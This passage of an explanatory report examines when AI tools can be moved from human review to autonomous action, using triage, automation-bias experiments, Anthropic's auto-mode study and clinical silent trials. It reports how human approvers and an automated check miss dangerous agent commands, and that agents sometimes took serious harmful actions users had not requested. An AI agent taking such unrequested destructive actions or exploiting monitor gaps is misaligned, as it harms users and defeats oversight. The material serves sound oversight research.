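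Systems that make decisions slowly in use but can be run quickly in tests are an exception. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system with one input a day could meet the aviation target after about 1.3 years of testing, if each test took a tenth of a second. The triage tool has some of this advantage, since a computer can replay old patient records much faster than patients arrive, but someone still has to establish the correct category for every record. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini looked back at their earlier paper and noted that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, so more of the doubt was now about whether the test could reliably distinguish right answers from wrong ones. They also denied having set a numerical limit for all software. The limit depends on the system and the evidence available about it.

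Critics have pointed out that large fleets collect evidence quickly. In a December 2025 mailing-list discussion, Derek Jones called one of RAND's figures, 400 years to measure the death rate to within 20%, "just silly". Jones calculated that 100,000 cars driven for an hour on 250 days a year would cover the required distance in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that judging a vehicle already in mass use is different from deciding whether to allow mass use. The same distinction applies to promoting an AI tool. The hospital will know much more about the tool after it has filed 30,000 patients on its own, but those patients will already have been exposed to the risk.

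### Using evidence from before the test

The calculations so far assume the hospital knew nothing about the tool before the first case. But it may have results from a silent trial, or a simple safeguard such as a rule that no patient with chest pain can go into category 4 or 5. Bayesian statistics can include this evidence. The hospital starts with a *prior*, its estimate of how probable different error rates are, and updates it as cases come in.

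When there are few or no errors, the answer depends heavily on the prior, and a hospital that invents the prior's details can end up with false confidence. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) addresses this with *conservative Bayesian inference*. The assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, and the method uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the least favourable answer.

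Suppose the hospital wants to show that the tool gives fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients a dangerously low priority. The developers aimed for 1 in 10,000, and earlier evidence makes the hospital 90% confident that they succeeded. In the least favourable case, there is a 90% chance that the rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 and a 10% chance that it is just over 1 in 1,000, a rate at which a bad tool is hardest to tell from a good one.

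The hospital then observes 830 clean cases. A good tool would produce that run 92% of the time, and a bad one 44% of the time. Multiplying these by the starting probabilities gives 0.90 × 0.92 = 0.828 for the good tool and 0.10 × 0.44 = 0.044 for the bad one. Since 0.828 is 95% of the total, the hospital can be 95% confident that the tool is good after 830 cases, instead of the 3,000 that the rule of three requires.

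If the hospital had started only 50% confident, it would have needed about 3,300 clean cases, and at 10% about 5,700. Zhao and colleagues found that starting confidence also changes RAND's requirement of 275 million miles. The requirement fell to 69 million miles with 90% initial confidence that the cars were 100 times safer than human drivers, and rose to 476 million with 10%.

The argument therefore depends on where the 90% comes from. Zhao and colleagues suggest simulations, checks on simple safety subsystems and the record of similar systems. That record has to be fairly long to support 90%. Under a formula in Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper, an assessor who starts with no opinion and sees n successes in n earlier projects should expect the next to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). A vendor that had succeeded at both of its earlier hospitals would reach 75%, and it would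 take eight successes out of eight to reach 90%. The new project would also have to be similar to the earlier ones.

High prior confidence also means that a failure adds more to the testing required. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, a single death raised the requirement to 3.88 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion under a standard calculation that initially treats all failure rates as equally likely. The conservative method requires more because the prior confidence may have rested on the car being nearly perfect, and a death is strong evidence that it isn't.

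Some statisticians object to building caution into the prior at all. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative", because cautious figures can backfire when someone uses them in a later decision. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, showing that a worst-case prior for one question, such as whether the rate is below a limit, can give an overoptimistic answer to another, such as how many failures to expect. To promote a system, the hospital would need to decide exactly what it is claiming before it chooses the prior.

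### How promotion undermines the count

All these calculations assume that the tested cases resemble future ones. Promotion can make that assumption false even when the software stays the same. A clean record that counts only the errors left after a nurse's approval does not carry over to A3, just as the safety case for A2 does not. The hospital would have to check the categories the tool originally proposed.

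Software updates create a similar problem. The simplest rule is to restart the count whenever the vendor changes the model, since a fix can introduce a new fault. Zhao and colleagues offer a less drastic option when the hospital has good reason to think the new version is no worse. By their formula, the hospital in the 830-case example needs about 240 more clean cases if it is 99% sure of that, and about 2,200, more than in the original test, if it is only 80% sure. The same calculation applies when a hospital moves an unchanged tool to a new site.

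The mix of patients matters too. If only ten of 1,000 clean cases are heart attacks, the test provides little evidence about how often the tool misses them. The rule of three is too rough for a sample of ten, but the exact calculation gives an upper limit of 26% on the miss rate. A tool that misses a quarter of heart attacks could still catch all ten, with a probability of about 6%. Similarly, a test run only on weekday mornings would be weak evidence of how the tool performs on Saturday nights.

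The hospital also has to find out about the errors. A patient sent home with the wrong category may collapse two days later and go to a different hospital, and inattentive reviewers miss errors, so the recorded error rate is lower than the true one. If the hospital learns of only half the errors, 1,000 cases with no recorded errors support an upper limit of 0.6% on the true error rate instead of 0.3%.

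The organization also needs to know what kinds of errors the system made. A triage system that gives a sprained ankle priority wastes a nurse's time, but one that sends a heart attack patient to the back of the queue may kill someone. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied logs that record failures without distinguishing false alarms from missed dangers. They found that even assessors who tried to use such logs cautiously could reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

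Finally, the cases may not be independent. During a flu outbreak, a hundred patients with nearly identical symptoms test the tool on much the same problem a hundred times. If 1,000 cases amount to only 100 different ones, the limit is about 3%, not 0.3%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) found that if an assessor doubts the independence of the tests, a growing run without failures can eventually reduce confidence in the system. A long run without failures is also what the assessor would expect if each result mostly repeated the one before.

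### Agreement is not accuracy

Hospitals often have no record of the correct category, so they may compare the tool with the nurses instead. Suppose the tool agrees with the nurses on 960 of 1,000 patients, and the nurses are correct on 900 of the 1,000. The tool's accuracy could then be from 86% to 94%. In the worst case, it repeats all 100 of the nurses' mistakes and is wrong in all 40 disagreements. In the best case, it is right in all 40 disagreements and repeats the nurses' other 60 mistakes.

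Even 1,000 agreements in a row would show only that the tool rarely disagrees with nurses. A tool trained on the nurses' past decisions may have learned their mistakes, such as underrating heart attacks in women, and those mistakes would never appear as disagreements. If the nurses see the tool's suggestion before deciding, some of the agreement may also come from automation bias.

To measure accuracy, the hospital needs a standard that does not depend on the tool's output. Salako and Muhammad recommend fixing the rule for a correct answer in advance and, where possible, applying it to what happened afterwards. For triage, the hospital could check whether a patient turned out to need urgent treatment.

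Reliability is harder to judge when the tool's decision changes the outcome. If a car brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have been unnecessary, and a patient who recovers after being seen immediately might have recovered anyway. Salako and Muhammad describe reconstructing what would have happened without the intervention, but warn that the result depends on the model used. A panel of senior clinicians reviewing each record without seeing the tool's category would face a similar difficulty, since they would also be judging what might have happened.

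### Better than what?

Once the hospital can measure errors, it has to decide how many are acceptable. It could set an absolute standard, such as fewer than 1 dangerous misclassification per 1,000 cases, or require the tool to be no worse than people.

An absolute standard is easier to test, because the hospital has only one error rate to measure. But it may keep out a tool that would make patients safer. Littlewood and Strigini gave the example of robotic surgery in 1993. Human surgeons fail fairly often, so a moderately dependable robot might reduce the risk even if it fell far short of aviation standards.

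Comparing the tool with people requires reliable data on people, which may not exist. Kalra and Paddock noted that official US figures may have missed 25% of injuries and 60% of crashes. The human benchmark also changes. US road deaths fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a car that matched people at the start of a long test might be worse than them by the end.

The number of cases needed also depends on what the hospital wants to show. Suppose nurses put 5% of patients in the wrong category and the tool's true error rate is 4%. Under the formula Kalra and Paddock used for cars, the hospital would need about 2,500 cases for an 80% chance of showing that the tool is better than the nurses. If it only wanted to show that the tool's error rate is below 6%, it would need about 620. This is a *non-inferiority test*, and the extra percentage point is its margin. At 20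 patients an hour, a one-point margin permits one extra wrong category every five hours, and no formula can determine whether that is acceptable.

For a move from A2 to A3, the right comparison is a nurse working with the tool, not a nurse working alone, because that is what the hospital is replacing. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the nurses corrected 15 of the tool's 50 errors and introduced five of their own, which left 40. A tool that makes 50 errors without supervision might match nurses working without it, but promoting it would still increase errors by a quarter.

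Others would accept more uncertainty at the start. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) proposes deploying a vehicle when its expected safety is acceptable but still uncertain, if the developer can rely on feedback after deployment to reduce the uncertainty quickly. Strigini mentions a related argument from RAND that adopting driverless cars early would make roads much safer sooner, and notes that this raises ethical questions about transferring risk between present and future users. A hospital that promotes its tool on 250 clean cases makes a similar trade, which might be justified if the hospital would notice errors quickly and could put the nurses back.

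## Experiments on how well people review AI output

Moving the triage tool from A2 to A3 removes a nurse from the process, so the hospital needs to know how many of the tool's errors that nurse was catching. AHRQ, the US government's healthcare quality research agency, cautions that people do not always review AI output effectively or consistently.

A short formula gives the errors that remain after review:

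residual harm = error rate × (1 − catch rate)

If the tool is wrong about 5% of patients and the nurses catch 30% of those errors, 3.5% of patients still end up in the wrong category. The formula weights all errors equally, regardless of how harmful they are, and leaves out errors that reviewers introduce, such as the five correct entries the nurses changed in the earlier example.

Logs of everyday work do not show what share of AI errors reviewers catch, so experimenters plant errors, or use cases with known answers, and count how many errors the reviewers notice.

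### Early experiments on automation bias

The best-known early experiment used technology that is now dated. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments. According to Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, eighty undergraduates used a joystick to follow a moving target while responding to 100 other events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. The aid stayed silent on six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The researchers had warned these students that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always right.

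Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Students followed the aid's wrong instructions 65% of the time.

The aided students still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100, compared with 84 for students without the aid. They got about 11 more right on the 88 events that the aid handled correctly and about six fewer on the 12 where it failed. The losses would outweigh the gains if the 12 events were engine fires and the 88 were routine radio calls.

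Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) described a simulator trial in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning. They had five other indicators to check, and said afterwards that the warning alone would not have been enough to diagnose a fire.

Skitka then tested remedies on 144 more students. Students made both kinds of error just as often when they had a second crew member, were ordered to verify every instruction, or saw the word "Verify" beside each one. Students who were taught about the two kinds of error followed an average of 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

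In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a national security task. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly or fully obscured aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. Most then saw a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied who gave the advice, how well tested the adviser was, and whether the advice was correct.

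Participants switched their answer after 23% of recommendations. Those with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to switch after AI advice, at 25%, compared with 20% for those with the least background and 16% for those with the most. This measure includes switches to both right and wrong answers, so it shows how readily people follow advice, not how many errors they catch. The participants were members of the public. Horowitz and Kahn argue that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft and have no reason to do it differently from anyone else, though military operators would have had more practice than the participants' five rounds.

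The standard reference in medicine is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images. With each mammogram they saw a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
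|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group was wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. These figures do not carry over directly to a working hospital. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the AI was simulated. A system that was wrong 30% of the time would probably not stay in use for long in a clinic, and radiologists who noticed its errors might stop trusting it. The radiologists saw a suggestion for every image, so the study also could not show how well they would have rated the 12 difficult images without one.

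### Doctors and recent AI tools

A study published in July 2026 tested a commercial AI tool. Ten readers interpreted mammograms unaided and then, six weeks later, with the tool, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. When the tool missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% to 39%. Eye-tracking cameras showed that their gaze also settled on those images less often and for slightly shorter periods.

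The readers handled false alarms much better. They cleared 39% of the healthy cases that the tool had wrongly flagged, compared with 21% when they worked alone. These percentages are rough because the study had only ten readers and 60 test cases. But if people find it easier to reject a false alarm than to notice a missing one, that is a problem for triage, where the most dangerous error is putting a very sick patient in a low-urgency category.

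Advice from a language model is longer and more persuasive than a score on an image. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

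Physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. These averages include the three cases without planted errors. If both groups did equally well on those, the gap in first-choice diagnoses on the other three was about 29 percentage points. Only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on doctors who read the flawed advice may have been larger.

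One common proposal is to show doctors the sources behind an AI system's answer so that they can check it. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 46 physicians in dermatology. For each of 16 questions, the physicians gave an answer, saw the AI system's answer and citations, judged whether the citations supported that answer, and could then revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

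The harm came mostly from wrong answers that looked well supported. In 48 cases, a physician started with the right answer and the system gave a wrong one. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) when they thought no citation supported the system's answer, but in only 8 of 23 (34.8%) when they thought at least one did. The researchers did not randomly assign how convincing the citations were, so harder questions may explain part of the difference. These physicians had committed to an answer before seeing the system's, a common suggestion for preventing automation bias, but they still gave up the correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases.

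Wrong AI advice does less damage in some settings. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomized crossover trial in which pathologists reviewed lung tissue with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, but only 12 observations met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer. The errors in this trial were ones the AI happened to make, while researchers designed the errors in the Pakistani trial to be clinically significant.

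A reviewer who catches some of an AI's errors does not necessarily improve on the AI alone. A doctor who corrects ten AI errors but overrules ten correct answers adds time and cost without improving accuracy. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, summarizes three randomized trials in which doctors worked with AI. The doctors did not clearly outperform the AI alone in any of them.

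### Programmers and hidden defects

Experiments with software are cleaner because researchers can test whether code works. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 programmers complete six short tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed a visible test in two, and passed the test but contained a hidden defect in the other two. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that passing the test did not guarantee correct code.

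The programmers fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39%. In 79% of the cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. An organization that asks its reviewers whether they are checking carefully enough may therefore get a misleading answer. The time they spent was a better guide. Programmers averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it.

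The catch rate also varied widely, from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest. It rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their earlier solutions turned out. Self-rated beginners in the programming language caught 17% and advanced programmers 57%, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

A visible failure may also have made participants more attentive for a short time. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, and the overall catch rate was about the same before and after a visible failure, so the effect needs a larger test.

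Checking finished code is also different from approving an agent's actions while it works, because a command can delete a database without leaving any trace in the code. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. A company could review code very well and still have almost no effective check on what its agents do.

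### One dangerous command per session

The largest experiment on approving actions comes from Anthropic, whose coding agent, Claude Code, edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explained that the agent's original default was to ask for approval before every file change and command, which is human-confirmed action. In *auto mode*, an automated check allows or blocks each action.

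Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study that compared human reviewers with an automated check. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Anthropic then put the same commands through the automated check.

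The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, and the automated check stopped 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reported that the check stopped 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers stopped only six that the check allowed. The remaining figures follow by subtraction:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
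| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

By the residual-harm formula, if an agent attempted 1,000 dangerous actions of this kind, 864 would get past the testers, 110 would get past the automated check, and about 104 would get past both. Adding human review to the automated check stopped only six more of the 1,053 commands.

Testers stopped six of the 116 commands that the check missed. They would have stopped about 16 if they had caught these commands at the same rate as the rest. The shortfall suggests that people and the check tended to miss the same commands, so an organization that adds a second safeguard cannot assume that the two will fail independently.

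The testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. If careless testers got through requests faster, some of that decline may have occurred because they made up more of the group that got that far. Fatigue cannot fully explain the low catch rate, since testers approved more than four in five dangerous commands even early in a session.

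### From the study to a new default

On August 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default a week later for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. Users who had chosen a different default could keep it. Large organizations had to opt in at first, which gave their administrators time to review the change. On October 22, the company said auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps.

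With auto mode, Anthropic openly made the promotion from human-confirmed to delegated action, and it cited evidence for doing so. Its standard was that auto mode be at least as safe as an average user clicking through requests, rather than an ideal reviewer who reads every command, since few users work that way. In real use, people approve 97% of these requests.

Besides the tester study, Anthropic examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm. In separate tests with deliberately hostile inputs, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, found weaknesses in the check. Anthropic then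 worked on them, and the check's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

Even so, Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. It says auto mode relies on automated classification and so does not eliminate risk. An 11% miss rate may be tolerable when the worst outcome is a lost draft, but much less so when one mistake could erase a company's customer records.

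The advice to review high-stakes changes can be consistent with the study, because a developer who spends ten minutes examining one change to a live database is doing something quite different from a tester clicking through a fiftieth routine request. But the study did not measure that kind of careful review, so its results cannot show how much safety the developer adds.

### How far the result reaches

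With 1,053 testers, the 13.6% figure has a sampling margin of error of only about two percentage points. A larger source of uncertainty is that the testers and the commands they saw may differ from those in real work.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result because it sells the product and benefits if people can leave it running for longer. It disclosed the most important numbers, including the six commands that only people stopped, but another organization would need to repeat the study to settle the matter. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), which proposes a competing system, reports that the same automated check stopped few harmful commands in one of the paper's own tests. The 89% figure may therefore not hold for other sets of commands.

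The testers were also working outside their own projects. A developer whose own files are at risk might read a request more carefully than someone paid to finish a task in a test environment. But that developer may also have approved thousands of harmless requests over several months, far more than any tester saw in a session, and might read less carefully as a result. The study cannot show which effect is larger.

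The experiment also tested only one kind of error, a clearly dangerous command. Many damaging mistakes look harmless, such as a command that is safe in one folder and destructive in another. People who know a project well might notice those more often than an automated check would. The published results leave out false alarms. A check that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command, so an organization choosing between people and software would need to know how much legitimate work each one stops.

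A promotion can also change how much the system does. Business customers that adopted auto mode produce about 25% more code changes, according to Anthropic, and more activity creates more chances for something to go wrong. But at the study's catch rates, dangerous actions would have to increase almost eightfold before auto mode let through as many as manual approval did. Auto mode could therefore still be safer for routine coding even if the study substantially overstates the automated check's advantage.

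The case is weaker for Anthropic's other apps because the published figures cover only Claude Code, and an agent that handles email or documents can make different mistakes. Extending the default to those apps changes the scope of the safety argument, much as using the triage tool for chest pain instead of sprained ankles would.

### Remove the reviewer or repair the review

One reading of these experiments is that human review is nearly worthless and organizations should stop paying for it. In Anthropic's study, people added almost nothing to the automated check. A second crew member did not help Skitka's students, and 20 hours of AI training did not protect the Pakistani physicians from bad advice. Keeping an ineffective reviewer can do harm if managers approve riskier uses because they believe someone is checking.

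Most of these reviewers may instead have been given a badly designed task. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of reports about agents damaging files, found that approval requests often show a command without its effects. A short command can run a hidden script, so a user who reads every word may still not know enough to decide. Anthropic found that its users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval but only 3% of individual requests. Plans may give people more to disagree with, but the gap suggests that the same users do engage when they can judge what they are asked to approve.

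Catch rates in these experiments also improved with feedback and training. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, the rate for hidden defects nearly doubled after participants learned how their earlier work had turned out. The students in Skitka's experiment followed about a third fewer wrong instructions after learning about the errors people make with automation. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) likewise conclude in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from case studies of cars, airliners and air defence, that training, design and better processes can reduce automation bias.

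There is still little evidence that human review can be fixed. Even in the better second round, programmers missed about half of the hidden defects. *AI Consilium* cites a randomized study in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate even when it came with visual explanations. Cutting the number of requests would probably help, but the testers' 17% catch rate early in a session suggests that it would not be enough. No experiment described here brought human reviewers close to the 89% that Anthropic's check achieved on its own test.

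For frequent, low-stakes actions, replacing human reviewers with a tested automated check therefore looks better than asking them to try harder. People may be more useful reviewing a small number of consequential decisions, if they have enough time and have information the automated check lacks, which makes them less likely to miss the same errors. A hospital could test whether its own reviewers catch such errors by planting some in the work they review.

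Anthropic's study offers much less support for removing reviewers without replacing them. With a catch rate of 13.6%, reviewers let through 864 of 1,000 dangerous actions. With neither reviewers nor an automated check, all 1,000 get through, which is 16% more. A hospital would be removing reviewers without replacing them if it moved its triage tool to A3 because of the study but had no tested check to take over from the nurses.

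## Clinical trials and silent trials in hospitals

The hospital can test its triage tool alone in a silent trial, which hides the output from staff. This shows how the tool would perform without a nurse before any patient depends on it. A randomized trial tests the tool together with the people who work around it. Researchers randomly assign some patients to the new arrangement and compare their outcomes with those of the other patients.

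### How a silent trial works

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a silent trial at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. The model used ultrasound images of infants with a swollen kidney to predict whether a blockage would need surgery. These infants usually have repeated scans over several years, and some also have tests involving needles, catheters and radiation. A reliable early prediction could spare them much of this testing.

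The team first tested the model on a random fifth of the original data, held out from training. From August to December 2020, doctors treated new patients as usual while a separate research group ran the model on each visit's images and recorded its predictions. The researchers later checked which children went on to have surgery. They had set the model's threshold to catch about 90% of blocked kidneys, because missing a blockage would do more harm than a false alarm.

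The AUROC in the table is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen blocked kidney higher than a randomly chosen unblocked one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Sensitivity is the share of blocked kidneys the model flags, and specificity is the share of unblocked kidneys it does not flag.

| Test | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out part of the original data | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
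| First silent trial | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| Same patients, with age and side of the body added | 0.51 | 100% | 0% |
| Same patients, with images also converted to the original format | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
| Second silent trial, after retraining | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |

On live patients, the model flagged every kidney as blocked, mainly because the new images were PNGs and the original ones were JPEGs. Once the team saved the new images as JPEGs, the model worked again. The team had first suspected differences in the patients, who were younger than those in the original data and more often had the blockage on the right side, but giving the model this information barely helped.

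The team had used the first group of patients to repair the model, so it needed new patients to test the repair. The second silent trial covered 711 kidneys, of which 75 were blocked. At the rates in the table, the model would have caught about 73 of them and raised about 290 false alarms, so only one in five flagged kidneys was blocked. Flags with this accuracy could help a surgeon decide which patients to watch closely, but they would be a poor basis for letting software book operations.

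Hospitals can also use a silent trial to answer practical questions. Kwong and colleagues found that staff could get a prediction in under a minute without training. *Artificial intelligence in context* (2025) says a hospital can use the trial to choose risk thresholds and check that the tool works with the hospital's systems. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a project in England's National Health Service (NHS) that used AI to prioritize chest X-rays. The project team hid the results from clinicians at first, then used them to choose settings and prepare a safety case.

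### What stays unknown until staff see the output

A silent trial cannot show how people will behave once they see the tool's recommendations. The editorial *Translating machine learning innovations into clinical practice* makes the same point about tests on old records, which cannot show whether clinicians will use a prediction in their decisions. A silent trial measures the error rate in the residual-harm formula but not the catch rate.

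How much this matters depends on the promotion. If the triage tool is moving from A1 to A2, patient outcomes will depend heavily on how nurses respond to a completed entry. At A3, no nurse responds to the entry, so the silent trial's results are closer to what will happen in use. They are still not the same, because a nurse who knows the tool has assigned a patient to category 4 may stop glancing at them in the waiting room.

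Going live also makes accuracy harder to measure, because staff who act on the tool's warnings can change the outcomes it predicted. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of clinical AI after development, one of which found that this effect can make a successful model appear to be getting worse. A hospital that skips the silent trial may therefore lose its best chance to measure the tool's accuracy before staff responses affect the outcomes.

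In one encouraging example from the review, a model for deciding which patients needed blood cultures stayed accurate when researchers monitored it in real time with its outputs hidden, even as conditions in the hospital changed. But El Arab and colleagues found that silent trials still vary in method and have no common standard, so two vendors who both advertise a successful one may have run quite different trials. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) argues that success in a silent trial is not enough to justify going live. It recommends setting the acceptance criteria beforehand, naming the people responsible and having a way to reverse the change.

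### An eye test that no specialist reads

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, and early treatment can prevent blindness. In 2018, the FDA authorized IDx-DR to detect this damage. It was the first AI system in any field of medicine that the FDA allowed to make a diagnostic assessment without a clinician also interpreting the image. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) reported the evidence in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. Abràmoff founded the company that makes the system.

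The trial enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known eye disease at ten primary care sites. The developers locked the software before the trial began. Clinic staff with four hours of training photographed each patient's eyes, and the system reported whether the patient had more than mild disease. Expert photographers then took more detailed images of the same eyes. Specialists at a reading centre in Wisconsin assessed these images, and their judgement served as the correct answer.

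An eye specialist no longer read the clinic's photographs, but clinic staff still operated the camera, and a specialist would still examine everyone the system referred. In practice, this arrangement gave the system authority to clear patients but not to treat them.

Among the 819 patients with complete results, the system detected disease in 173 of the 198 who had it and cleared 556 of the 621 who did not. After statistical adjustment, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity 90.7%, above the targets of 85% and 82.5% that the researchers had discussed with the FDA beforehand. The sensitivity target applied to the observed result, so the system met it even though the true figure could have been below 85% (95% confidence interval 81.8% to 91.2%).

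The system cleared 581 patients, but 25 of them (about 4%) had the disease and would not have been checked again until their next screening. It did catch all 16 patients with the most advanced form. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes were getting eye examinations as often as recommended, so for many patients the realistic alternative was no examination at all. Abràmoff and colleagues also cited studies in which ophthalmologists examining the eye directly had found only 33%, 34% or 73% of cases.

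Removing a specialist can remove checks that nobody had listed as part of the job. The system checks only for diabetic disease, but a person reading the same photograph might notice signs of other diseases. In the trial, the system cleared six patients with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma.

Later studies support the argument that on-the-spot testing reaches more people. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* describes ACCESS, a randomized trial among young people with diabetes. All of those offered autonomous AI during a diabetes appointment completed the eye examination, compared with 22% of those who received a conventional referral and education. Of those with abnormal AI results, 64% then saw an eye-care provider. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* includes a US cohort in which 35.5%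 of patients screened with IDx-DR attended follow-up within three months, compared with 12% without it. However, the AI in that cohort assisted human graders.

The system produces results for fewer patients when the photographs are hard to take. In *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026) tested it on 875 patients at a German diabetes hospital and got a result for only 63.4%. Staff could not obtain images for 10.5%, and the system rejected the images of another 26.1%. In the 2018 trial, the system produced a result for 96.1% of patients with a usable reference reading.

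Part of the gap comes from how the German team ran the test. In the American trial, staff could retake photographs, and almost a quarter of patients needed drops to widen their pupils. The German protocol allowed neither drops nor retakes once the system had rejected an image. The German study's patients were also in hospital, ranged in age from 8 to 92, and some had known eye disease, so many fell outside the use the FDA had authorized. Patients without a result were much older on average than those with one.

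When the system gave a grade, it matched the specialist's examination 54.2% of the time. It rated the disease too severe in 41.0% of cases and too mild in 4.8%. Most of these errors were in the safer direction, though unnecessary referrals take up specialists' time. A clinic with similar results would also have to send more than a third of its patients to a specialist because the system could not grade them.

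A hospital that promotes a tool like this still needs someone who practises using the camera. The system could not analyse 46.9% of the images one medical student took on their first day, but by the fourth day it could analyse them all. After a 196-day break, the student's failure rate rose to 18.8%.

The maker reports that more than 1,000 clinics use the system. It also accepts liability for the system by contract, an arrangement that *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls exceptional. The system has more evidence than most of its competitors. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* lists a randomized trial and post-market evidence for it, but no post-market evidence for several rival eye-screening products.

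### One radiologist instead of two

In Sweden's breast screening programme, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could make the second reading unnecessary for most women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported the trial's final results in January.

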